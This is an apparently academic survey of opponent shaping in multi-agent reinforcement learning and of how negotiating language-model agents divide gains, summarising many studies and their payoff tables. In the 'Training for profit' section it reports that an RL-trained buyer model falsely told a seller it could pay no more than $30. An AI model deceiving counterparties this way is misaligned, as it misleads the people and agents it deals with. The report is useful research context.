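In Shah and Marden's example, one player got the outcome it wanted by exploiting the other's learning algorithm. Shah and Marden designed that exploit by hand. In *opponent shaping*, an agent finds such exploits itself, by choosing behaviour that influences what the other agent will learn. Some shapers calculate how their behaviour will change the other agent's next update. Others practise against a learner many times and keep whatever behaviour earned them the most over the learner's whole training.

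### Anticipating the next update

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which does the calculation. Let x be the LOLA agent's strategy and y the other agent's, and let R₁ and R₂ be their payoffs. LOLA predicts that the other agent will take a step of size α in the direction that most increases R₂:

ŷ(x) = y + α · ∂R₂(x, y)/∂y

A naive learner would improve R₁(x, y) while holding y fixed. A LOLA agent improves R₁(x, ŷ(x)), so its gradient has a second part:

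dR₁/dx = ∂R₁/∂x + α · (∂R₁/∂y) · (∂²R₂/∂x∂y)

The last factor is how much a change in x alters the other agent's step, and ∂R₁/∂y is how much the LOLA agent gains per unit of that step. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls this version exact LOLA, because the original LOLA uses a straight-line approximation of R₁.

In chicken, let u and v again be the two agents' probabilities of daring minus one half. A naive agent 1 changes u in proportion to −v, whereas by the formula above a LOLA agent changes it in proportion to −v + 2α(1 + u). The extra term is always positive, because u is never below −1/2, so it pushes the LOLA agent towards daring whatever the other agent does. Two naive learners that start out daring half the time stay there, because both actions have the same expected payoff. If one of them is replaced by a LOLA agent, it starts to dare more often and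 its naive partner responds by yielding, so the LOLA agent ends up with 3.5 and its partner with 1.5.

The slow firm in the price example also anticipated its rival's reaction, but it assumed the rival would make its full best response. LOLA assumes the other agent will take a single small learning step, or a few in later versions. It also requires the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and it models that agent as naive even when that agent is running LOLA too.

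### Training against a whole course of learning

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) drops the formula and treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment. Its agent, M-FOS, plays a larger game in which each move is the choice of a strategy. In games with two actions, M-FOS sees both agents' current strategies and picks its own next one. The agents then play a whole repeated game, the other agent updates its strategy, and M-FOS picks again. After 100 updates, a general-purpose training method adjusts how M-FOS picks strategies, with the aim of increasing its total payoff.

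Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The security level is therefore −2. They trained M-FOS with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many copies of an agent and keeps the best.

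| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive learner | naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS (genetic) | naive learner | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS (genetic) | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | M-FOS (PPO) | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA took about 59% of the surplus above −2, and the genetic version of M-FOS took about 80%. The PPO version of M-FOS left the naive learner with less than its security level, which is exploitation rather than lopsided cooperation. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between a strategy resembling extortion and plain defection. The naive learner improves only in small steps, so it never adapted in time.

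An opponent that adapts fully is harder to exploit in this way. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an agent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and plays a best response to it. M-FOS then earned −0.71 with a strategy close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had found by algebra. If this opponent always cooperated, it earned about −1.58, which gave it a quarter of the surplus.

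M-FOS exploited LOLA when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, but ended up sharing almost equally with LOLA when they trained it with PPO. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a shaper will find an advantage.

In the version of chicken used to test M-FOS, each driver gets −100 in a crash and 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. M-FOS scored 0.97 against a naive learner, which scored −1.03. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −1 by always yielding, so M-FOS took nearly all of the surplus, as a leader that commits to daring would.

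In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) combined M-FOS's separate networks for playing and for choosing strategies into one network, called Shaper. A shaper has to remember earlier moves in the current game so that it can reward and punish the other agent, and earlier games so that it can track how that agent is changing. Shaper does both with a single memory that lasts through all of the other agent's updates.

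Their results show that a shaper can gain without making the naive learner worse off. In a version of the dilemma set in a grid world, where cooperating takes a series of moves, Shaper earned 22.4 per game and its naive partner 21.5. When a naive learner took Shaper's place, it earned 5.6 to 6.3 and its partner 5.6 to 7.0. M-FOS earned 15.5 in the same game and its naive partner 23.9, much as the leader in the price example raised its rival's profit by more than its own. In the simpler Coin Game, however, where players can collect coins that reduce the other player's score, Shaper earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4. Khan and colleagues criticise the Coin Game as a test because simple strategies can shape a partner in it.

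### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether language models can shape each other in the same way. They used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each copy read the rules and the last moves as text and answered with a single letter. The naive copy updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five such games and saw a running count of all outcomes so far.

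| | Two naive models | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. An extortion strategy could earn at most 3.67 from an opponent that keeps getting at least 1. The shaper earned more than that because its opponent kept cooperating for a payoff near 0. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while so that the opponent would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by defecting, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the opponent fails to discover this.

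The chicken result is lopsided cooperation, because the opponent earned 1.01, only 0.01 more than the 1 it could guarantee itself. Two naive models averaged 2.00, but their payoffs were similarly unequal in every run. One went straight and earned about 3 while the other swerved and earned about 1, and the winner varied between runs.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won simply because it had more information. They gave one of two naive models a count of the outcomes in the current game, and it won in 80% of runs of chicken. They then changed the letters that stood for the other model's actions, which changed that model's initial habits, and the better-informed model lost every time. A shaper won against both kinds of opponent.

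This control does not account for the shaper's slower learning. The shaper updated a fifth as often as its opponent, with a learning rate a tenth as large. In chicken, learning slowly can by itself make an agent the leader, so it may explain some of the shaper's advantage. A naive model that learned as slowly as the shaper would have been a useful comparison.

Shaping can also help the opponent. In a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely hunt a hare alone, naive pairs averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper in the pair, both earned about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried a dilemma in which they gave the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The shaper led the naive model to cooperate, and the naive model earned 2.86. When they rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs instead, the equilibrium shifted to one in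 which the shaper cooperates while its opponent defects, so a shaper rewarded only for the total can end up with much less than its opponent.

### When both agents are shapers

In most of the pairs so far, only one agent was a shaper. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when shapers face each other. In their dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

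Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers against naive learners, and the shapers learned extortion, even if they started out always defecting. When the researchers paired two of these extortioners and let both continue learning, the pair moved to mutual cooperation. Shapers trained in mixed groups, where each one met both naive learners and other shapers, also ended up cooperating with each other, but in groups made up only of shapers, everyone defected.

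The naive learners give a shaper something to gain by cooperating. When an agent that always defects plays with a naive learner, it learns that a little cooperation now makes its partner more cooperative later. It cannot learn this from playing with another shaper, because that shaper doesn't visibly update between games. Lu and colleagues had relied on the same effect when they first trained M-FOS only with naive learners, and then gradually replaced these with copies of M-FOS.

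LOLA can reach cooperation without a mixed group if it looks only a few steps ahead. Its prediction of the other agent then stays close to what that agent is doing, which has a similar effect to playing against another shaper. With many steps, the predicted agent becomes an imaginary naive learner that gives in. Two such LOLA agents each tried to extort the other, and both earned little. Adding the ordinary gradient, which responds to the other agent's actual strategy, improved their payoffs.

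Meulemans and colleagues calculated these results from exact formulas, then trained neural networks from samples of play. A naive learner that updates on a hundred parallel games barely reacts to any one move, but that small change affects how it plays all hundred games afterwards. Their training rule, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with the later payoffs in all those games. COALA-PG shapers extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, whereas networks trained with M-FOS's rule ended up defecting.

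### Learning within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed the separate naive learners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026). Neural networks with memory can change their behaviour in response to what has happened so far in a game without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Such an agent can learn quickly within each game and slowly across games, as training adjusts its weights.

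Weis and colleagues used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues and games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that cooperated with some random probability in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they had. Some were trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and others with predictive policy improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues introduced. PPI trains a network to predict how the game will continue and then favours actions that lead to high predicted payoffs. With both methods, and over 10 random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

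To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out within a game what kind of opponent it faced, and to play a best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to extort it.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training then turned this into a lasting habit.

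In the second step, the new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, because its larger share came from a smaller total. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25, which leaves its partner at most 0.5. An extortioner could approach 1.5 against an adaptive follower that gave in completely.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

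They also removed one ingredient at a time. When the learning agents met only each other, they defected, because they had never needed to adapt to different opponents. (For PPI, this test also removed the fixed strategies from the network's initial training data, so it changed two things at once.) The agents also defected when each was free to adapt but received a description of its opponent at the start of the game. An agent that knows it faces another learner can follow a separate rule for that case and always defect. Without that knowledge, it has to keep responding to its opponent's behaviour, since the opponent might be a fixed strategy that rewards cooperation. Responding leaves the agent open to extortion, and here that vulnerability helped both agents.

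### Why mutual extortion can end in cooperation

The earlier finding that two extortioners gain nothing from each other holds only if neither can change its strategy, so it need not contradict this result. For example, two copies of Press and Dyson's extortioner with χ = 3 are stuck in mutual defection in the usual prisoner's dilemma.

If one of them cooperates once and both then return to their usual probabilities, it loses 1 point in that round. But the other extortioner sometimes cooperates in response, and some further cooperation follows before both return to mutual defection. Over all these rounds, the one that cooperated first gains 3.25 points on average and the other gains 9.75. A learner that detects this gain will start to cooperate more often after mutual defection, and the other learner will do the same because it has the same incentive. Both extortion strategies therefore disappear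 as the two learn, because a player that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection no longer enforces its threefold share.

This calculation favours an equal split only because both agents change at the same pace. If one learns to cooperate while the other keeps its extortion strategy, the cooperator gains a third as much as the extortioner. An agent that updates faster, or notices the 3.25 points sooner, could become fully cooperative while its slower partner is still extorting it. Whether the slower agent would then become more generous depends on whether the faster one still punishes defection. If the faster agent has learned to cooperate unconditionally, the slower one earns most by defecting.

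### Equal agents in an equal game

The experiments on mutual extortion were well suited to producing equality. Weis and colleagues paired learners with the same network design and training method, as did Meulemans and colleagues in their main experiments. Their dilemma also has only one outcome with the highest total payoff, which gives both agents 1. Under the most extreme extortion, one agent would get 1.5 and the other 0, for an average of 0.75. An average close to 1 therefore shows that these pairs shared equally, but they could not have cooperated fully and still shared unequally in this game.

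Chicken would be a harder test, because extortion there can mean daring in every round. If two extortioners both dare, each does better by giving in, as in the dilemma. But once one yields, the other is already getting its highest payoff and has no reason to yield in return, so they never start the exchange of favours that drew the two extortioners out of mutual defection in the dilemma.

When Lu and colleagues ran M-FOS against itself in chicken, its average payoff was −0.01. This doesn't show whether the agents shared equally, because the average would be 0 if both always yielded, and also if one always dared and the other always yielded, with payoffs of 1 and −1. Two naive learners also averaged 0.

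M-FOS and LOLA are unequal shapers, and when they played chicken, the agent that could commit first earned more. When M-FOS had to start from a random strategy, LOLA dared first and earned 0.87, while M-FOS earned −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its starting strategy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5, less than LOLA could have guaranteed itself.

The best evidence for a fair division in a richer game comes from Meulemans and colleagues. In CleanUp-lite, two players collect apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a river. The players can share the cleaning in many ways, and each can zap the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than they did with other kinds of shapers. When two COALA-PG shapers met, they divided the cleaning more evenly than pairs trained with other methods. However, the two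 shapers were equally capable and had the same training rule.

Meulemans and colleagues also report that COALA-PG agents could shape M-FOS agents into cooperating. Weis and colleagues' only unequal pair was the new learner and the frozen one, and the new learner extorted its partner. Agents from different developers would usually differ in memory, update speed or training data. None of these studies systematically varies those factors between two agents that are both learning to shape, in a game with several cooperative outcomes. This work therefore does not establish whether mutual extortion would still lead to an equal split, or whether the slower or better-informed agent would keep the larger share.

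### Two agents that both expect to lead

Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each when they played each other in Lu and colleagues' version of chicken. A crash scores −100 and the other outcomes average at most 0, so the agents crashed in roughly 86% of rounds. After a single update, LOLA usually went straight with high probability, leaving the other driver to swerve.

The LOLA gradient in the milder chicken game used earlier shows why neither agent backs down. Suppose both agents dare almost all the time. A naive learner would back down, because its gradient is −0.5. A LOLA agent's gradient is 3α − 0.5, where α is the size of the step it expects the other agent to take. If α is greater than 1/6, the gradient is positive and the agent continues to dare. Each agent expects the other to back down within the next step, so both keep earning only 1.

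Levi and colleagues trace this failure to the Stackelberg strategy, the best strategy a leader can commit to. They show that many shaping methods approximate it. LOLA replaces the follower's best response with one gradient step, and the Good Shepherd uses many steps. M-FOS learns from experience, so it approximates the Stackelberg strategy only if its opponent behaves like a follower. When two agents both play Stackelberg strategies, neither follows, and researchers describe this behaviour as arrogance.

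Arrogance is harmful only in some games. Levi and colleagues call a game *non-coincidental* if the two players' Stackelberg strategies together are not a Nash equilibrium. Chicken is one, because each driver would lead by daring, and if both dare, either would do better to swerve. In a stag hunt, each player would lead by hunting the stag, which is also the best response to the other player hunting it, so both get the best outcome.

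Non-coincidental games are not always dangerous either. In the price example, a firm that leads sets its price at 24, expecting its rival to choose 22. If both firms lead, both charge 24 and each earns 480. This is not an equilibrium, since either could earn 484 by cutting its price to 22, but both earn more than the 441 they would get if neither led. The firms' arrogance raises prices for buyers, whereas in chicken the drivers' arrogance harms the drivers themselves. An opponent in chicken could cause that harm on purpose just by running the same algorithm.

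Levi and colleagues propose *welfare equilibria*, which generalise Stackelberg strategies using a welfare function. This function scores outcomes and can count both agents' payoffs, so an agent need not choose its strategy as if only its own payoff mattered and the other agent would always adapt. This can lead agents to a good equilibrium even in a non-coincidental game.

The agent still has to decide which welfare function to use, and the right choice depends on its opponent. Levi and colleagues' method, Welfare Function Search, treats this as a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown at first. The agent tries different welfare functions over several rounds of learning and increasingly favours the ones that have probably worked best. It therefore relies on evidence about whether the other agent follows, instead of assuming that it will.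 They report that the method finds better outcomes for both agents when it plays against itself, without doing worse against naive learners.

An outcome can be better for both agents and still be unequal. Suppose one welfare function leads an agent to dare in chicken and another leads it to yield. Against a naive learner, daring earns the agent 3.5, so it will keep daring and take the whole surplus. Against a copy of itself, daring earns only 1 if the copy also dares. But if each agent judges the two functions by its own payoff, the choice between them is itself a game of chicken, and one agent may settle on daring while the other settles on yielding. They then avoid the crash, but one earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. An equal split would require both agents to value equality enough to give up the chance of the larger share, and they could still fail to cooperate if they disagreed about what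 is fair.

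## How negotiating language models divide the gains

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it negotiates. It responds to what the other side writes but, unlike the shapers built on Gemma, does not learn from one deal to the next. Two such models therefore don't settle into the roles of leader and follower over thousands of rounds. If one regularly takes more, the cause predates the conversation. That model may be more capable, for example, or its prompt, its role as buyer or seller, or its earlier training may favour it.

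In a negotiation, either side can walk away, so each side's security level is what it gets without a deal, normally zero. If a buyer would pay up to $50 for an item that costs the seller $30, a sale creates a surplus of $20. At a price of $48, the seller gets $18 of it and the buyer gets $2. Both do better than they would without a sale, and no other price would be better for both. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show how evenly the agents divide the surplus.

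### Capability

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that more capable language models wasted less of the joint gain when they negotiated, and that stronger models extracted more from weaker ones. They studied more than 5,000 games between over 30 models, which divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which public projects to fund. They measured capability by LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Play switches from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

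The weaker side can lose even when the total gain grows. Suppose two equally strong agents split a gain of 80 evenly, and a stronger agent then replaces one of them. If the total rises to 90 and the stronger agent takes 60% of it, the weaker agent's payoff falls from 40 to 36.

The type of game matters, though it is less clear how. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, compares what each agent receives with a standard fair share. It finds the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while agents deciding on public projects mainly had trouble coordinating when money was scarce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, identify treaty bargaining as the game most robust to gaps in capability.

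Capability also predicts the split less well when the two models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing contracts that set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The prompts gave both agents the payoff formulas but no advice on what to offer.

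The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. Before accounting for delay, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's equilibrium, and this delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on how patient the agents were supposed to be.

In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which is exploitation rather than lopsided cooperation. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

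When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the split depended heavily on who had made the model:

| Provider | Buyer's average share of the surplus | Range across its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google (Gemini) | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

The two copies were equally capable, so capability cannot explain these differences. Qwen's pattern suggests that it concedes easily when selling. The same tendency appeared in sales to other companies' models, where Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus, while Gemini kept 48%.

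Within one family, the stronger model got more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to a copy of itself, the buyer received 37.9% of the gains. When the buyer was the weaker GPT-5-mini, it received 35.2%. Choosing which model in a family sells and which buys could move the split by about 17 percentage points, and the same choice with models from different companies moved it by 7 to 18 points.

### Patience written into the prompt

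In Liang and Xu's experiment, the split depended most on each agent's patience, which the prompt set as a discount factor. Patience explained 90% of the variation in the split that they could trace to the experiment's settings.

Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect this. In the standard model, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. The agent making an offer gives the other just enough to make waiting for its own turn no better. If the first proposer has a discount factor of δ₁ and the other agent δ₂, the first proposer's share is

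(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%. If its own factor is 0.95 instead, it gets 69%, because it loses less by waiting and the other agent knows this. If only the other agent's factor is 0.95, the first proposer's share falls to 34%. The agents agree immediately in every case.

A firm that sends a language model to negotiate can prompt it to be more or less patient than the firm's real cost of delay warrants. For example, a firm that loses 10% of a deal's value per round can tell its agent that it loses only 5%. In Rubinstein's model, this would raise the first proposer's share from 53% to 69% if the other side believed it. If both firms overstated their patience in this way, the first proposer's share would be 51%. With real language models, Liang and Xu find that the best patience setting depends on the model and on whether it buys or sells.

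However, the agents in this experiment knew each other's discount factors, so the prompt worked like a leader's visible commitment. A real supplier would not normally see its customer's prompt and would have good reason to doubt any claim about patience. The 90% figure also depends on how widely the researchers varied patience compared with everything else, so it may not hold in other markets.

The form of communication also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini. For Google's mid-range and strongest models, the same restriction favoured the seller.

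### Easy agreements and missed gains

When a deal covers more than price, agents can enlarge the surplus as well as divide it. Suppose fast delivery is worth $10 to a buyer and costs the seller $2. Including it adds $8 to the surplus at any price, because the price only moves money between them.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called AgenticPay. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals, in markets that range from one buyer and one seller to many of each. The agents see pictures and descriptions of the product and negotiate terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Neither side knows how much the other values each term. Five models each played both buyers and sellers.

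The models reached agreement easily. Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, and the average conversation lasted 3 to 7 rounds of a possible 20. But the agreements left 33% to 43% of the largest possible surplus unclaimed.

At most 8.9% of each model's agreements were both efficient and fair. The fairness test was somewhat lenient. It required the product of the two agents' shares of the largest possible surplus to be at least 0.2, so a 72% to 28% split of the full surplus would pass.

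Many efficient deals were not fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of efficient deals, at 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, 14.5% of agreements were efficient and 8.1% were both efficient and fair. More than half of GPT-5.4's efficient deals were therefore fair, compared with about 40% of Claude's.

### Knowing what the other side wants

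In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they know each other's preferences. The agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They used a large Qwen model for the main experiment and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1.

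Each agent's outcome was scored from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. Giving both sides the information raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148. When only the seller had it, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell.

The models had understood the information, and their written reasoning often named the other side's priorities correctly early on. To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues compared successive offers. A good negotiator concedes something the other side values and asks in return for something the negotiator values more. The models often conceded without getting enough back, and sellers were more accommodating than buyers.

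The final contract depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. Cosentino and colleagues also tried making the agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

A Stackelberg leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, but these experiments show that this knowledge is of little use to an agent that can't use it to make demands. A general-purpose model that is good at describing others' interests may still be easy to exploit.

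### Training for profit

Models can learn to bargain harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from another copy of the same model. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. After a successful deal, the buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it had captured:

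(budget − price) / (budget − cost)

The buyer received 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The seller's weights did not change, and the software stopped it from selling below cost.

The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. These soon became so low that sellers refused to deal, so the buyer raised them. Later in training, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it kept the conversation going and still closed about 90% of its deals.

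In one test, a model acting as the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. Before training, it offered $50 and then paid the full $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved up to $30 and falsely told the seller that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, so the buyer got the benefit of a commitment to $30 without having made one.

The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the untrained buyers, on 128 products new to the trained buyer. Gains are average shares of the available surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The seller's gain is roughly the rest of the surplus in completed deals.

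| Seller | Buyer | Deals closed | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | trained Qwen 30B | 92% | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 30B | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | trained Qwen 30B | 75% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Against the kind of seller it had trained with, the small trained buyer gained nearly twice as much as GPT-5.4. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, gained 0.34. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training, the trained buyer gained more than twice as much as a GPT-5.4 buyer. But it closed fewer deals, so the two sides together gained 0.75 instead of 0.91.

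Weis and colleagues' agents also learned to extort a partner whose weights were frozen. The seller here still made concessions within a conversation, which the buyer could exploit.

The seller did much better when Liu, Chen and colleagues told it to reject nearly every offer, which cut the trained buyer's gain to 0.12. The untrained version of the same model averaged −0.37, and the other buyers they tested roughly broke even or lost a little. The trained buyer gained 0.50 against a seller that insulted it and 0.70 against one that begged for a higher price.

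Simpler programs had already done well by bargaining hard. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares how people, two language models from 2024 and programs that calculate offers statistically perform in the same trading game. People captured 59% of the possible surplus and the language models 62%. The statistical programs reached up to 80% by proposing very self-interested trades, even though the other players often rejected them.

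Liu, Chen and colleagues trained only the buyer, and the gains went to the buyer, whose developer had paid for the training. If the seller had learned in the same way, both might have opened with extreme offers and got stuck, as the buyer did early in its training.

### Equal splits and restraint

Models without such training often lean towards equality, sometimes leaving both sides worse off. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents play a four-round game in which they share a stock of materials. Each agent earns points by completing its own projects, which need particular combinations of materials. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock, neither earns anything.

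The games used only problems that each model could solve alone when it saw all the information, but pairs of models still often missed the best joint plan. Across 720 games, the reasons included sticking to early proposals, losing track of earlier promises and splitting the materials equally by default.

Taking turns with materials can be as fair as splitting them equally and earn each agent more. Suppose two agents share six units of wood each round. Each has a large project that needs five units and earns 100 points, and a small one that needs three and earns 30. Over four rounds, each agent earns 120 points if they split the wood equally and 200 if they take turns using five units.

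Talking helped the agents. When their goals conflicted most, they achieved 63% of the best joint result with messages and 18% without, but they found the best plan in only a third of those rounds.

Instructions to be fair can have a similar drawback. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, bargain over road space. One represented driverless cars and the other human-driven cars. They reached an agreement as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road. If they had not agreed after five rounds, the simulation divided the road according to traffic, and the delay cut the value of both shares by about a third.

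| Agents told to be fair | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| neither | 32% |
| human-driven cars only | 55% |
| driverless cars only | 84% |
| both | 99% |

When both agents were aggressive, they used nearly the whole road in 42 of their 43 agreements. When both were fair, they did so in only 73% of negotiations, because each had claimed too little. Fairness still helped overall, since the aggressive agents failed to agree in more than two thirds of their negotiations.

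It also mattered which agent received the instruction. This may be partly because the agent for human-driven cars cited slow reactions and larger safety gaps to justify claiming more room, even when it was supposed to be fair. It agreed in 70% of negotiations without background information about traffic, compared with 55% when it had that information. These results come from one small model, with three runs for each of 45 traffic mixes in every condition, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

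*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that LLM agents showed restraint without negotiating. Google's Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each firm values a unit at b, and its payoff is the quantity it produces times the difference between b and the total that all firms produce. Each firm would like to produce more, but when all of them do, they all earn less.

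With two firms and b = 15 for both, the game went as follows:

| | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Round 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| Round 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The two firms started at the Nash equilibrium. Firm 1 then cut its production, which lowered its payoff by 1 point and raised its rival's by 5. The rival cut its production too, and by round 5 they had reached the highest possible total payoff, split equally. When the researchers made the rival overproduce in a later round, Firm 1's model increased its production in response, then cut it again once the rival had done so. In the final round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, it played its best response.

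The models' written reasoning often referred to fairness, but their restraint depended on the prompt. When Yao, Chen and Zhang told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents played the Nash equilibrium. To get cooperation in their other game, about sharing a resource, the researchers explained in the prompt how lower bids would help everyone. They also advised the agents to match low bids and punish exploitation, so the agents' behaviour in that game shows little about what they would do by default.

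The restraint also depended on the firms being similar. When the gap between their values of b was small, the agents still produced equal amounts, but beyond a certain gap they suddenly switched to best responses. Yao, Chen and Zhang describe this as a limit on how much profit an agent will give up to stay level with its rival.

The following example shows what the weaker firm can lose. Suppose b is 15 for firm 1 and 12 for firm 2.

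| | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 3.375 | 27.8 | 17.7 |
| Both play best responses | 36 | 9 |

Firm 1 could raise its payoff by about 5.9 in a single round if it stopped matching firm 2. If b were 15 for both firms and each produced 3.75, the gain would be only 3.5. The more unequal the firms are, the more the stronger one gives up by treating the other as an equal, so this kind of fairness breaks down when the weaker firm most needs it. If firm 1 stops matching firm 2, its share of the total rises from 61% to 80%.

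### First proposals and real users

In a market with many sellers, an agent can also gain an advantage by answering quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop on behalf of invented customers and others represent invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The customers' agents search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

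All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when search worked ideally, and results became much worse as the market grew.

Rubinstein's model also favours the first proposer, but only slightly when both agents are patient. The bias in the simulated market is much larger and has a different cause. A customer's agent could wait and compare offers, so the fast business gains from a weakness in the buyer's judgement, without needing to threaten or commit to anything. Slow learners can become leaders because others adapt to them, but in this market the fastest business has the advantage.

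Some firms already use such agents. Liang and Xu mention Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. Neither their experiment nor the Microsoft simulation measures how such deals divide the gains.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to real use because it involved real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

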